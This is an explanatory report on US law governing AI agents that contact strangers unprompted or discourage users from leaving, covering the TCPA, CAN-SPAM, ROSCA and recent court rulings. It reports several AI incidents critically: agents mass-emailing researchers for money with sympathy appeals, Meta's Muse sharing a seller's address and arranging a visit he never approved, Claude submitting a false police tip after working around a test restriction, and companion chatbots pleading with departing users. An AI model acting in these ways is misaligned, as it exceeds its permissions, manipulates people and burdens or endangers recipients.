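# Rules for AI agents that contact people unprompted or resist being disengaged

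## What counts as unrequested contact and as obstructed exit

AI agents are programs that use an AI model to work through a task over many steps and act on outside systems, for example by sending email or placing phone calls. Some agents now write to people who never asked to hear from them, and some chatbots answer a user's goodbye with a message that makes it harder to leave. Both behaviours take up people's time without their agreement.

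Telemarketers, spammers and subscription businesses were contacting people unprompted or making it hard for them to leave long before language models existed, and legislators responded with rules on automated calls, commercial email and cancellation. In the United States, the main federal statutes date from 1991, 2003 and 2010. Congress wrote them with human salespeople, recorded messages and bulk mailings in mind, so how well they fit software that chooses whom to contact and writes its own messages depends a good deal on their exact wording.

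### Agents, contact and exit

Definitions of an AI agent vary but overlap heavily. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* is typical in defining an agent as a system that perceives its surroundings, acts on them with some autonomy and uses tools to reach particular goals. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) adds that a language model determines which actions to take, in what order and how many, while the program is running. An agent's tools may include email and messaging, so the person who starts it can set a goal without choosing whom it will write to.

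One example of an AI agent is a program that, when a homeowner asks it to get three quotes for a leaking boiler, searches for plumbers, emails several of them, reads the replies and asks follow-up questions. A program that only explained how boilers work would not qualify. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, included a product only if it could change things in the world directly as well as converse, work with little supervision, pursue a complex goal by using tools at least three times on its own, and adapt to loosely specified tasks. In *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), the UK Competition and Markets Authority similarly distinguishes agents, which sense, decide and act, from older automation, which follows preset rules, and from today's chatbots, which mostly generate responses.

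Many companion chatbots, which are designed to sustain a friendship or romance with the user, do not count as agents. They become agents when the operator (the company that makes the system available) gives them a way to act, such as messaging the user hours after a conversation has ended. The distinction hardly matters for obstructed exit, because a chatbot with no tools can still plead with someone to stay.

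Unprompted contact is a message or call that the recipient did not request and did not trigger with a message of their own. On Christmas Day 2025, Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, was furious to receive an effusive thank-you email from an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5. Willison (2025) reconstructed the events from the logs in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*. The nonprofit Sage, which runs a public experiment called AI Village, had given its agents the goal of doing random acts of kindness. One of them chose Pike, found his address in a public code contribution, and sent him a six-paragraph email through Gmail.

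The email counts as unrequested contact even though it sold nothing, because the definition depends only on whether the person asked for it. A plumber's reply to an enquiry does not count, nor does a delivery notice that a customer signed up for. A companion chatbot's midnight message to its own user counts unless the user requested such messages.

An exit signal is anything a person does to show that they want contact to end, such as hanging up, clicking "unsubscribe", deleting an account or saying goodbye. Software can register a click without interpretation, but it has to interpret a goodbye, since people phrase it in dozens of ways and sometimes keep talking afterwards. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) treats a farewell as the social equivalent of the button that closes an app.

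Exit resistance is conduct by a system that delays or discourages a person who has given an exit signal. De Freitas and colleagues open with an example in which a user says it is time to head out, and the AI companion replies that it wants to say one more thing first. The term does not imply that the conduct is wrong. Exit is also delayed by a word processor that asks whether to save a draft, a cancellation page with a single discount offer, or a chatbot that responds to a goodbye with a crisis-line number because the user's earlier messages mentioned suicide. Few people would want to ban all of these, and much of the legal difficulty is in distinguishing them from replies like the companion's.

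AI safety researchers use similar words for a different problem, which is whether an AI system would interfere with its operator's attempt to shut it down. The "emergency stops" that Staufer and colleagues recorded for each agent belong to that problem. A user who closes a chat ends only that conversation, and the system keeps running for everyone else. An operator can have complete control over a chatbot that sends every departing user a plea to stay, and may have designed it to do so. Consumer law is concerned with the user trying to leave, and the operator's ability to shut the system down does not help that user.

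### Users and recipients

Rules on contact and exit protect both users and recipients. A user, such as a person saying goodbye to a companion app, has agreed to some relationship with the agent or chatbot by opening an account, accepting terms and perhaps entering a card number. A recipient, such as Pike, is someone an agent contacts who is not its user and has agreed to nothing.

A user who signs up for a chatbot agrees to let it answer questions. It is much less clear whether that agreement also covers a message at midnight, or a string of messages after the user has stopped opening the app. But the user knows which company to complain to and usually has a settings page. A recipient has no account or settings, and may not know who operates the agent or even that the sender is an agent. In the products that Staufer and colleagues examined, most agents did not disclose by default, to users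 or to third parties, that they were AI.

The interests of users and recipients can also conflict. The Competition and Markets Authority worries that an agent may not be a "faithful servant" of the consumer who relies on it, because a business could steer it toward the business's own profit. But an agent that serves its user faithfully can still burden recipients. The homeowner with the leaking boiler loses nothing if the agent emails sixty plumbers instead of three, and may get a better price. Each of the sixty has an enquiry to read, and at most one gets the job. Designing agents to serve their users better will not fix this problem and might make it worse.

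### Why unwanted contact became a matter for law

The case for regulating unrequested contact is that it takes up recipients' time, which senders have no financial reason to consider. If a message costs *c* to send and brings in a gain *g* with probability *p*, sending it is profitable whenever *pg* is greater than *c*, however long the recipient spends reading and deleting it. For example, if one message in 100,000 earns the sender $50, the mailing is profitable as long as each message costs less than a twentieth of a cent. If each recipient spends five seconds on it, those 100,000 messages use up about 139 hours of other people's time. Economists call this an externality, and it gets worse as *c* falls.

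When Congress regulated telemarketing in the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA), it counted more than 300,000 solicitors calling more than 18 million Americans every day, according to findings attached to the U.S. Code section *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment*. That is about 60 people per solicitor, roughly what one might expect when a person has to make every call, but a machine that plays a recording isn't bound by that limit. Congress concluded that residents regard automated and prerecorded calls as a nuisance "regardless of the content or the initiator of the message", and that banning such calls to homes, except with consent or in emergencies, was the only effective protection.

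Congress reasoned about email in much the same way when it passed the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, whose text is in the U.S. Code's *Controlling the Assault of Non-Solicited Pornography and Marketing* (2022). It estimated that unsolicited commercial mail had grown from 7 percent of all email in 2001 to more than half. Recipients could not refuse delivery, so they paid for storage, spent time sorting, and risked losing messages they wanted. The Congressional Research Service's *Spam* also described the cost to internet providers, which had to upgrade their systems and might pass the expense on to customers. Storage is cheap now, and the argument today rests almost entirely on the attention that unwanted messages take up.

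Agents widen the gap between the sender's effort and the recipient's in a way that bulk mail did not. Mass mailings used to be generic, and a letter that showed real knowledge of its reader took somebody time to write, which limited how many were sent. The AI Village agent sent thank-you notes to three well-known programmers within about half an hour on Christmas morning. A diligent person could have matched that pace, but no person had to spend the half hour. Willison objected that the experiment wasted the time of people who had nothing to do with it. The burden on recipients can also build up without anyone intending it, as when agents on a platform called iLands sent one academic about 40 emails in a week (Koebler, 2026, *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*).

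Not every uninvited message is harmful. Job offers and warnings about security flaws, for example, often arrive unrequested. The Congressional Research Service notes that defenders of commercial email call it a legitimate form of marketing that some consumers want, and the 1991 findings mention balancing privacy against freedom of speech and trade. American law has mostly set conditions on contact and banned the most intrusive kinds outright.

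Rules on leaving have a somewhat different basis. The person once agreed to something, and the business now profits from each further month or minute, so it benefits from delay. In the findings that open the U.S. *Restore Online Shoppers’ Confidence Act* (ROSCA, 2010), Congress described sellers who signed people up for free trials and then charged them periodically until they cancelled, although the customers had expected a chance to accept or reject the offer when the trial ended. Lawyers call this arrangement a negative option, a sale in which silence counts as agreement to keep paying.

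### Where a rule can act

Rules for a voice agent that rings households to sell solar panels can apply before contact, during contact and at exit. Before contact, they can determine whether the agent may ring a given household. During contact, they can cap the number of calls or require the agent to identify the seller. At exit, once the person has said "take me off your list", they can require somebody to record the request on a suppression list, the sender's record of people it must not contact again, and require every later campaign to check that list.

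Rules that apply before contact are either opt-in, forbidding contact until the person agrees, or opt-out, allowing it until the person objects. The TCPA is opt-in for artificial or prerecorded voice calls to home and mobile phones, which require the called party's prior express consent, with exceptions such as emergencies. For sales calls more generally, people can opt out through the Do Not Call Registry, which the Federal Trade Commission set up in 2003, according to EBSCO's overview of telephone regulation. CAN-SPAM is also opt-out. A business may send commercial email to a stranger if the message includes a working way to decline more, and it must stop within ten business days of a request.

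The choice between opt-in and opt-out rules determines whether the sender or the recipient has to act. Under an opt-out rule, a person contacted by forty unrelated senders has to object forty times. That was tolerable when senders were companies with marketing departments, but it seems less so if anyone with an agent can become a sender.

Both statutes treat existing customers differently from strangers, which is the legal counterpart of the distinction between users and recipients. The TCPA's definition of a telephone solicitation excludes calls to anyone with whom the caller has an "established business relationship". CAN-SPAM exempts "transactional or relationship" messages, such as order confirmations and recall notices, from most of its duties. CAN-SPAM also uses "recipient" more broadly, to mean any authorised user of the address that received the message, including customers. The act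 applies mainly to email whose primary purpose is to advertise or promote something, so nearly all of it probably wouldn't apply to a thank-you note like the one to Pike.

ROSCA requires an online seller that uses a negative option to disclose the terms, obtain express informed consent before charging, and provide "simple mechanisms" for stopping recurring charges. A free companion chatbot that pleads with its user not to leave makes no phone call, sends no commercial email and charges no card, so none of the three statutes clearly covers it.

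Two federal agencies do most of the enforcement. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates telephone and other communications networks and writes the detailed rules under the TCPA. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair or deceptive practices across most of the economy and is the main enforcer of CAN-SPAM and ROSCA. State attorneys general can also sue under those two laws.

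Some of these laws give individuals a private right of action, which lets them sue over a violation without waiting for an agency, and others do not. Under the TCPA, a person who receives an unlawful artificial-voice call can claim $500 per violation or their actual loss, whichever is greater, and a court may triple the award if the violation was wilful or knowing. Ten thousand unlawful calls expose a caller to $5 million in damages before any tripling. CAN-SPAM lets internet access providers sue but not the people who receive the emails, though recipients can complain to the FTC.

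Congress passes statutes, which can authorize agencies to write rules. The TCPA, for example, directs the FCC to issue regulations and lets it exempt some kinds of calls. An agency can revise a rule without a new act of Congress, which is useful when technology changes quickly. But a rule is also easier to overturn than a statute, because a court can set it aside if the agency exceeded its authority or skipped a required step. In July 2025 a federal appeals court set aside an FTC rule on subscriptions on procedural grounds, before businesses had to comply. According to the law firm Revision Legal, the rule would have entitled people who subscribed online to cancel online, without having to call a retention line. The ruling did not affect ROSCA, a statute that still requires sellers to offer a simple way to stop the charges, but the FTC has to argue in individual cases about what "simple"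 means.

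## How AI agents come to contact people unprompted

The decision to contact someone can be harder to trace with an AI agent than with a telemarketing call, which usually happens because a person bought a list of numbers and decided to ring them. An agent's message may result from a goal that somebody typed weeks earlier, a permission the user switched on once, a company's schedule for bringing back people who have stopped using an app, or a test that turned out to have a live internet connection. A rule that requires consent or caps the number of messages works only if somebody can apply it before a message goes out. Whether such a rule works therefore depends largely on who chose the recipient and whether a person approved the message.

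### Goals that need other people

An agent that can't reach its goal alone will tend to look for people who can help. Typically, someone gives it an objective, such as earning money, along with a budget and tools that include email. The agent makes a plan that requires a customer, a donor or an expert. It searches the web for people whose work looks relevant, finds a public address, and sends a message based on what it has read about them. Unless someone has added an approval step, the recipient is the first person to see the message.

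In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) reproduced in full an email he received that describes this process from the agent's side. The agent, which signed itself "Tenner" and described itself as an autonomous instance of Anthropic's Claude, wrote that it had a rented server, a cryptocurrency wallet holding $4.75 and 24 hours to turn that into $10. It was working under three rules, none of which concerned writing to strangers: not to borrow its operator's identity, not to forge documents or defeat identity checks, and never to claim to be human to anyone who sincerely asked.

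Tenner's account also suggests that agents like this end up in people's inboxes because email is much more open than other services. Captchas kept the agent off several Mastodon servers, GitHub refused connections from its data-centre address, and payment services settled payments too slowly for a 24-hour deadline. But the agent set up its own mail server without a domain name, a card or a phone number, and mail providers accepted six of its seven outgoing messages.

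According to the agent's own account, which is the only evidence, it chose Schneier and sent the email itself, with no sign that a person approved it. It offered him its list of obstacles as research he might find useful and did not ask for money. Schneier guessed that the models had learned from their training text to write to him about security problems, because many human strangers do. A second agent had sent him a survey of the traps that some websites hide in their signup forms to catch bots, and suggested he might link to it.

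### The iLands emails

The largest known case comes from iLands, a platform where people create AI agents with names, personalities and memories. According to the platform's documentation, as described in Kgomo's *When the Senders Are Machines*, an agent with the right permissions can look things up online and write to people from an email address of its own. On 31 August 2026, the founder of a database product published an email from an iLands agent. Two days later, Tom's Guide's *AI agents are now emailing researchers on their own* described multiple cases of agents writing to academics who study AI, and by mid-September several journalists had complained in print about iLands in particular.

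The agents wrote because they needed money to keep running. On iLands, a token is a unit of account, not one of the word fragments that language models process. The founder, Kaixin Tang, explained in a post that Smith (2026) reproduced on Mastodon that about 1,000 tokens cover a dollar of computing and that an agent spends them whenever it thinks, replies or creates something. New agents start with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens. Agents spent an average of about 230 tokens, or 23 cents, a day, so an average agent would run out in about 13 to 43 days unless it earned more.

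At the same rate, a $20 job would cover an agent's running costs for nearly three months, so sending an email is worthwhile even when a reply is very unlikely. Ordinary spam works the same way, except that the spammer is seeking profit rather than money for running costs. Koebler pointed out that the people who set up the agents could in theory profit too, although a common subject of the emails was how little the agents were earning.

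Most of the pitches offered small pieces of research or writing. One agent offered to check an article's facts for $20, another to describe what it saw on exposed surveillance cameras, and a third to explain, for a fee, what an AI agent is. An agent calling itself Leo Ashford wrote to Smith, who runs the newsletter Tedium, to correct a story on its error page about the origin of the "404" code, and then offered its services. Smith recounted the exchange in Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) and was especially annoyed because he is a freelancer who sells that kind of work himself. Codega (2026), in *An “AI Agent” is begging us to buy their D&D module*, described an agent named Valdris that instead asked a games site for access to its announcement section so it could advertise a five-page adventure.

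Some of the agents appealed to sympathy. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) quoted one named Yun, which had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20 and described looking for work as "a survival mechanic for me". Its profile picture appeared to show a child. Running out of money was less serious than the emails implied, because an agent whose balance reaches zero enters a recoverable pause that iLands calls Deep Rest. By Tang's figures, 173 of more than 27,000 agents were in that state.

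Jeff Sebo, a New York University professor who writes about AI consciousness and welfare, estimated that he received about 40 of these emails in a week. He told Koebler that he began noticing them on 9 September, and some arrived less than half an hour apart. Nearly all opened with a reference to his research. A few only asked him questions, but most asked for money, as a donation or as payment for work.

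Forty emails to one professor could have come from agents that were not coordinating. If thousands of agents separately search for someone who might care about an AI that is running out of money, a scholar of AI welfare will come up repeatedly. Even if every email came from a different agent, the senders would have made up about 1 in 700 of the agents on the platform. Each could have sent him one polite email without any information about the others, in which case a limit of one email per agent would not have protected him.

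Tang's explanation is consistent with this. He apologised to Sebo and wrote that the company's review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails, but he accepted that the burden on recipients was just as real. iLands added an unsubscribe option, and Koebler confirmed that the new link let people refuse all email from the platform. Tang said the company was still reviewing limits on sending rates, controls for stopping contact, and "cross-agent deduplication", which would presumably keep many agents from writing to the same person.

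The statement comes from the company's own review, and it doesn't rule out considerable encouragement from the company. iLands supplied the email addresses and designed an economy in which agents run short of money. In late October its home page, *The User-Generated Agent Network*, still presented cold emails as success stories. One featured agent wrote to the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord and became the first on the platform verified to have earned dollars. Another got a paid commission after writing to the philosopher Henry Shevlin to look for work. A songwriting agent on the same page gets customers through a public shop, so agents can earn money on iLands without writing to strangers.

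The available evidence suggests that the agents picked the recipients. It is harder to establish whether their human owners approved any of the messages. Kgomo, who received a polished offer of market research from an agent called Christopher, noted that he could not tell from the text what instructions the agent had followed or whether a person had reviewed the message. Another agent told Ord that a human reviewed its decisions about publication, but that does not show that a human approved the email to him.

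### Goals without money

Agents also write to strangers when they have nothing to sell. An AI Village agent emailed a thank-you note to Rob Pike while pursuing a goal set by Sage, the organisation that runs the project. Sage did not choose Pike as the recipient; the agent did, and nobody approved the email. After complaints, Sage told its agents not to send unsolicited email, which suggests that Sage could have ruled it out from the start.

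Shevlin had received an email of this kind in February 2026, months before the iLands wave, from an agent called Aris. *An AI Agent Emailed a Philosopher to Ask If It Was Conscious* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times profile in which Aris wrote to him about his work on machine consciousness. A Stanford student had left Aris free to pursue its own research in its downtime and seems to have had no particular recipient in mind. Shevlin replied, but the conversation ended almost at once because Aris had hit its token budget.

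An agent with an email account may interpret instructions like "be kind" or "follow your interests" as a reason to email somebody. These instructions sound harmless because they don't mention outsiders, and the person who typed them may only learn about the message from the recipient.

### Agents that write in their user's name

Users connect personal agents to their existing email or marketplace accounts and give them permission to handle messages there. When an enquiry arrives or a task comes up, the agent writes a message and sends it from the user's account. The message appears under the user's name, though the user may never see it.

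Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) summarised the Guardian's account of how Muse, Meta's personal agent, dealt with a buyer on Facebook Marketplace. Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto who was using Muse, had listed a keyboard. When a buyer named Usman asked whether it was available, Muse immediately replied that it was, then agreed a price and sent him Robb's address. Usman arrived several hours later with his wife and daughter, texted that he was there and got the answer "yep I'm here!" Robb was out and knew nothing about it. The family gave up after 20 minutes. An hour later Muse apologised, still writing as Robb, with the excuse that he had got "tied up".

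Usman had written first, so most of Muse's messages were replies and fall outside the definition of unprompted contact. It is less clear whether the apology does. But Usman believed throughout that he was talking to Robb, and strangers came to Robb's building whom he had not knowingly invited. In that respect Robb was less protected than the owner of an iLands agent, whose home address was never at risk.

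Nobody approved the individual messages, but Robb had given some permission beforehand. He had entered his address as the pickup location but says he never agreed to let Muse share it with buyers. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies*, he had a standing setting that let Muse answer Marketplace messages, and he expected it to ask again before anyone visited. Meta opened an investigation. Sood (2026) noted in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used authorisation it already had. Muse later wrote "I never asked for consent", but a model's explanation of its own conduct is weak evidence of what its settings allowed.

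Sataua (2026) treated the incident in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* as a question about how much access such agents should have. That access is growing quickly. Fortune reported in December 2026, in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, that OpenAI had opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can send email, browse and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects, without waiting for a request.

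That last ability brings personal agents closer to unprompted contact than Muse's replies were. A user who tells an agent to find a dentist has chosen the task and lets the agent choose the dentist. If the agent notices an overdue check-up in the user's calendar and emails a dentist on its own, the agent has chosen the task too. Whether a person sees the email before it is sent will then depend on how the product asks for approval and how soon users tire of giving it.

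### Products that message their own users

Companies have sent "we miss you" emails for decades. A chatbot can send a similar message that draws on the user's earlier conversations, so it reads more like a note from an acquaintance. In July 2025 Business Insider reported on leaked guidelines for a Meta project to train customisable chatbots to follow up with users unprompted. One stated purpose was to improve re-engagement and retention.

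The guidelines allowed a chatbot to follow up only within 14 days of a conversation the user had started, and only if the user had sent it at least five messages in that period. If the user ignored the first follow-up, the chatbot was not allowed to send another.

Here Meta chose the recipients through a rule that applied to every user, and software wrote each message without a person approving it. Because Meta controlled all the chatbots and could see who had replied, it could enforce such limits centrally. The rule also treated silence as a refusal, so users could stop the messages without having to find a settings page.

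None of this establishes that the users wanted to hear from the chatbot. Sending five messages is evidence of interest in a conversation, but possibly only that conversation. For example, a person who asked a cooking chatbot five questions about a single dinner would pass the test.

### Tests that reach real people

Companies test agents by giving them realistic tasks. A tester might ask a model to report a broken streetlight, expecting the report to stay inside the test. If the model has a live internet connection, it may find a real city's reporting form and submit it. The city employee who opens the report cannot tell that it came from a test.

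In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune reported that in one of these incidents, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders.

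The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic called the overall impact of the incidents minimal. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic classed the submission as unintended, so it appears that no person chose the police department as a recipient or approved what the model sent. A false murder tip can do more damage than an unwanted sales pitch because detectives may spend time on it and it could cast suspicion on an innocent person.

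Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This is more reliable than telling the model to leave real people alone, because it works even when the model misjudges what is real. Products like Muse or Dots can't use this fix, since they have to contact real people to be useful.

### How much of this there is

Most of the available counts come from recipients. Sebo's figure works out at nearly six iLands emails a day. Smith got more than a dozen in three days, or over four a day, and Tangermann's newsroom received more than a dozen in six weeks, a little over two a week. These are rough tallies by people with public addresses who write about technology or AI, the people agents would find when looking for a sympathetic reader. The tallies are good evidence that some individuals faced a heavy burden, but they are a poor guide to how many such emails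 the average person gets.

Figures from senders would be more informative. Sage reported in November 2025 that AI Village's Claude agents had sent about 300 emails in two weeks to charities and games journalists. The agents had invented most of the addresses, which means far fewer than 300 people can have received one. iLands publishes running totals of its agents, their posts and the agents that have acted on X, but the headline figures on its home page do not include emails sent. The platform listed 77,508 active agents on 23 October, compared with the roughly 27,000 that Tang cited in September. If each agent had kept sending email at the same rate, the volume would have nearly tripled, though the unsubscribe link and any new sending limits should have reduced it.

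The other cases are single incidents or descriptions of what a product can do. Robb's keyboard was one sale, while Meta's chief executive said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts. Other sellers may have had the same experience without posting screenshots, or it may have been rare. Meta's 2025 limits cap the follow-ups a silent user can receive, but they do not show how many users received one. Kgomo argued that a claim about the scale of sending would need delivery records covering a defined period, which the companies that run the agents are best placed to hold.

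## Permission and disclosure before the first contact

In the United States, whether an AI agent needs permission to contact a stranger depends mostly on the channel. The agent needs prior consent to call a mobile phone using an artificial voice, but not to send an email or most texts that it writes to a person it has picked out. European law generally requires consent before marketing to individuals through any of these channels.

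A gap in the rules for one channel weakens the rules for the others, because an agent with a phone line, an email account and a messaging login can use whichever one the law permits. A telemarketing firm, by contrast, tends to stay with the phone because it has had to hire callers or rent a dialling system.

### Consent to voice calls

The TCPA bans calls to mobile phones in "an artificial or prerecorded voice" without prior express consent, whether or not the caller is selling anything. An agent therefore needs consent even if it is calling a philosopher's mobile phone to discuss consciousness.

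Landlines get less protection than mobiles. The FCC has long exempted noncommercial calls to homes, up to a limit, and the ban does not cover most office lines. An agent could call a professor's desk phone without the consent it would need to call her mobile.

FCC rules are stricter for telemarketing calls. The person must first give written consent by signing an agreement (electronically or otherwise) that clearly authorises the seller to make marketing calls in an artificial or prerecorded voice. The seller may not require this consent as a condition of buying anything. Telemarketing is a broad category. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Seventh Circuit Rules Text Messages Are Not “Telephone Calls” Under TCPA* (2026) quotes the statute's definition of a telephone solicitation, which covers any call or message meant to encourage someone to buy, rent or invest in something, and the FCC defines telemarketing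 in nearly the same words. An agent that offers to fact-check an article for $20 is encouraging someone to buy a service.

In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the written-consent requirement. According to Olshan's *In the Fifth Circuit, Giving Your Phone Number Can Now Count as “Express Consent”*, Radley Bradford had signed up for a pest-control plan and put his mobile number on the agreement. The company later sent him prerecorded reminders to book renewal inspections. He booked four before suing over the lack of written consent. The court held that oral consent is enough and that Bradford had consented by giving the company his number. Snell & Wilmer's *Fifth Circuit Holds TCPA Does Not Require Written Consent for Telemarketing Calls* explains that the court found nothing in the statute that separates telemarketing from informational calls.

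The Fifth Circuit's decision applies in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Fifth Circuit Holds TCPA Does Not Require Prior Express Written Consent* (2026). Elsewhere the FCC's rule still stands, though defendants can now ask other courts to reject it. The FTC's separate Telemarketing Sales Rule requires a written agreement before a company makes prerecorded sales calls to consumers.

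*Bradford* probably doesn't help an agent that calls strangers. Bradford had given his number to the company that called him. Agents usually find contact details by searching the web, and a number on a staff page is public but hasn't been given to anyone in particular. The decision matters more for a chatbot's own users. Someone who entered a mobile number when signing up for a companion app has done roughly what Bradford did, so in those three states the operator could argue that its chatbot may phone them. That argument would be weaker if the user gave the number only to receive login codes.

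### Whether a responsive AI voice is "artificial"

All of this assumes an AI agent's voice is artificial in the sense Congress meant. The FCC adopted that reading in February 2024, a few weeks after thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls imitating President Joe Biden. It did so in a declaratory ruling, which interprets existing law and creates no new rule. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Declares AI Robocalls Subject to Federal Telemarketing Regulation*, the FCC reasoned that technologies such as voice cloning produce an artificial voice because no live person is speaking to the called party. Callers who use AI voices must therefore get consent, identify themselves and, on marketing calls, offer an automated way to opt out.

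The ruling carries less weight in court than it did when the FCC issued it. Under the Hobbs Act, anyone who wants to overturn an FCC order has to ask a federal appeals court soon after the order appears. Many trial judges had concluded that they therefore had to accept the FCC's interpretations in lawsuits between private parties. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), a case about unwanted faxes, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that they do not have to. Judges must now interpret the TCPA themselves, giving the FCC's view only "appropriate respect", as Manatt's *Seventh Circuit Holds Text Messages Are Not “Telephone Calls”* reports. A company sued over AI calls can now argue that the FCC's ruling was wrong.

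The statute covers a voice that is artificial *or* prerecorded, so such a company has to show that its agent's voice is neither. It might argue that the voice is not prerecorded because the agent composes every sentence during the call, and TCPAWorld's *AI CALLS AFTER MCLAUGHLIN* accepts that this is plausible. The company might add that Congress in 1991 was worried about machines that played a message at people who could not interrupt, while its agent listens, answers questions and hangs up when told to.

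There are good reasons to count an AI-generated voice as an "artificial voice". Speech synthesisers were on sale in the 1980s, so people in 1991 would have understood the term to include a voice that a machine generates. And if Congress had meant only recordings, the word "prerecorded" would have been enough. TCPAWorld reaches the same conclusion on the weaker grounds that it is close to impossible to argue that a technology named artificial intelligence isn't artificial. The name of a technology doesn't determine what kind of voice it produces.

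The caller's ability to respond doesn't seem to matter either. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the restriction already covered soundboard calls, in which a human operator listens and plays recorded clips in reply, before AI voices arrived. It would be odd to require consent when a person chooses each reply but not when no person takes part. A court could still disagree, but a business would be unwise to rely on the argument that conversational AI falls outside the TCPA. The argument is stronger against the FTC's rule, which mentions prerecorded messages but not artificial voices.

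The word "artificial" may be too broad. Taken literally, it covers a person with a speech disability who makes calls through a device that speaks for them. EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, has urged the FCC to exclude such voices, although it supports strict rules for AI calls. But the ban does not cover a human caller reading a script written by a language model, since the voice is real.

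### The petition to exempt political calls

In a petition of 31 August 2026, Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, asked the FCC to waive its prior-consent requirement so that any caller could make noncommercial political calls to mobile phones in an artificial or prerecorded voice, "including an AI-generated voice", according to the FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026). The group planned to spend $175 million on the midterm elections of 3 November.

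The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) sets out the conditions that the petition proposes. Each caller could ring a line at most three times in 30 days, and would have to offer an automated opt-out, keep its own do-not-call list and make sure the recipient paid nothing. The FCC already allows noncommercial prerecorded calls to home landlines on similar terms, and it has exempted calls to mobile phones about package deliveries.

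Club for Growth argues that political speech deserves at least the same treatment as a delivery update. It also told the Associated Press, whose report ABC News published as *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026), that AI calls would help groups reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate. A later section takes up the free-speech argument. Delivery calls are a weak comparison for the burden on recipients, though, because someone who gets a call about a parcel has usually ordered something, and how many such calls they get depends on how much they buy, while the number of political calls depends on how many groups want their vote.

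Shepardson (2026) reported in *Conservative anti-tax group seeks FCC approval for AI robocalls* that the group also objects to the word "robocall", because a human starts each call before an AI agent takes over to conduct an interview. The human's role may matter under the TCPA's separate restriction on automatic dialling systems, but not under the ban on artificial voices, which applies however the caller dialled the number. The group seems to accept this, since it is asking for an exemption from that ban.

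Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the FCC's three commissioners, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". Some state and federal laws against deceiving and intimidating voters would still apply, but Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology told the Associated Press that an exemption could weaken a major deterrent. Two men received a fine of about $5.1 million in connection with the TCPA after their calls in 2020 falsely warned that voting by mail could lead to arrest. A consent rule is easier to enforce against such callers because nobody has to prove the message was false.

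*Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms* (Rouzer, 2026), written for the National Consumer Law Center, points out a more basic flaw in the proposed cap, which is that it applies to each caller separately. Many campaigns, committees and nonprofits could call, and if 40 of them used their full allowance, one voter could get 120 calls in 30 days without anybody breaking the rule. As with the iLands emails to Jeff Sebo, a limit on each sender does little to protect someone whom many senders contact.

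The FCC had not granted the petition by late October. Public comment closed on 19 October. EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026) reported that an FCC spokesperson had told Al Jazeera that the agency had no plans to move toward an order. On 30 October, four days before the election, EPIC was still publicising its request that the FCC deny the petition. The agency does not appear to have ruled on it since.

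### Text messages

For texts, the TCPA requires prior consent mainly when the sender uses an automatic dialling system, or autodialer. In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court limited that term to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator to store or produce phone numbers. An agent that reads a person's website, decides that she might need a fact-checker and texts the number on the page doesn't use such a generator, so it can text her without consent unless another rule applies. An agent that selects its recipients carefully is less like an autodialer, even if it texts thousands of them.

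In the same notice as Club for Growth's petition, the FCC sought comment on one by Joe Shields, who wants the agency to rule that a texting system is an autodialer if it uses "a perfunctory human being" only to click "send" on thousands of messages an hour. (Shepardson's article mistakenly applies the phrase "a perfunctory human being" to Club for Growth's calls.) Companies use a person this way to avoid the autodialer rules. After *Duguid*, an agent that sends texts with no human click might avoid them as well, because the definition depends on how the system handles phone numbers.

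The Do Not Call Registry also protects people from unwanted sales calls, and the FCC has extended that protection to texts. Someone on the registry who receives sales texts can complain to the FCC, but may no longer be able to sue. On 14 July 2026, the Seventh Circuit held in *Steidinger v. Blackstone Medical Services* that a text is not a "telephone call" under the part of the TCPA that lets people sue over do-not-call violations. The plaintiffs alleged that Blackstone had kept sending them texts advertising home sleep tests after they replied "STOP" or joined the registry.

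The judges relied on what the words meant in 1991. Dictionaries of the time associated telephones with sound, and Manatt notes that nobody sent a text message until 1992. The court also compared neighbouring provisions, most of which regulate "telephone solicitations". The statute defines that term to include "a telephone call or message", while the provision on the right to sue mentions only calls. Under *McLaughlin*, the FCC's contrary view did not bind the court. This approach favours companies that send texts but not those that use AI voices, because machines could already speak in 1991.

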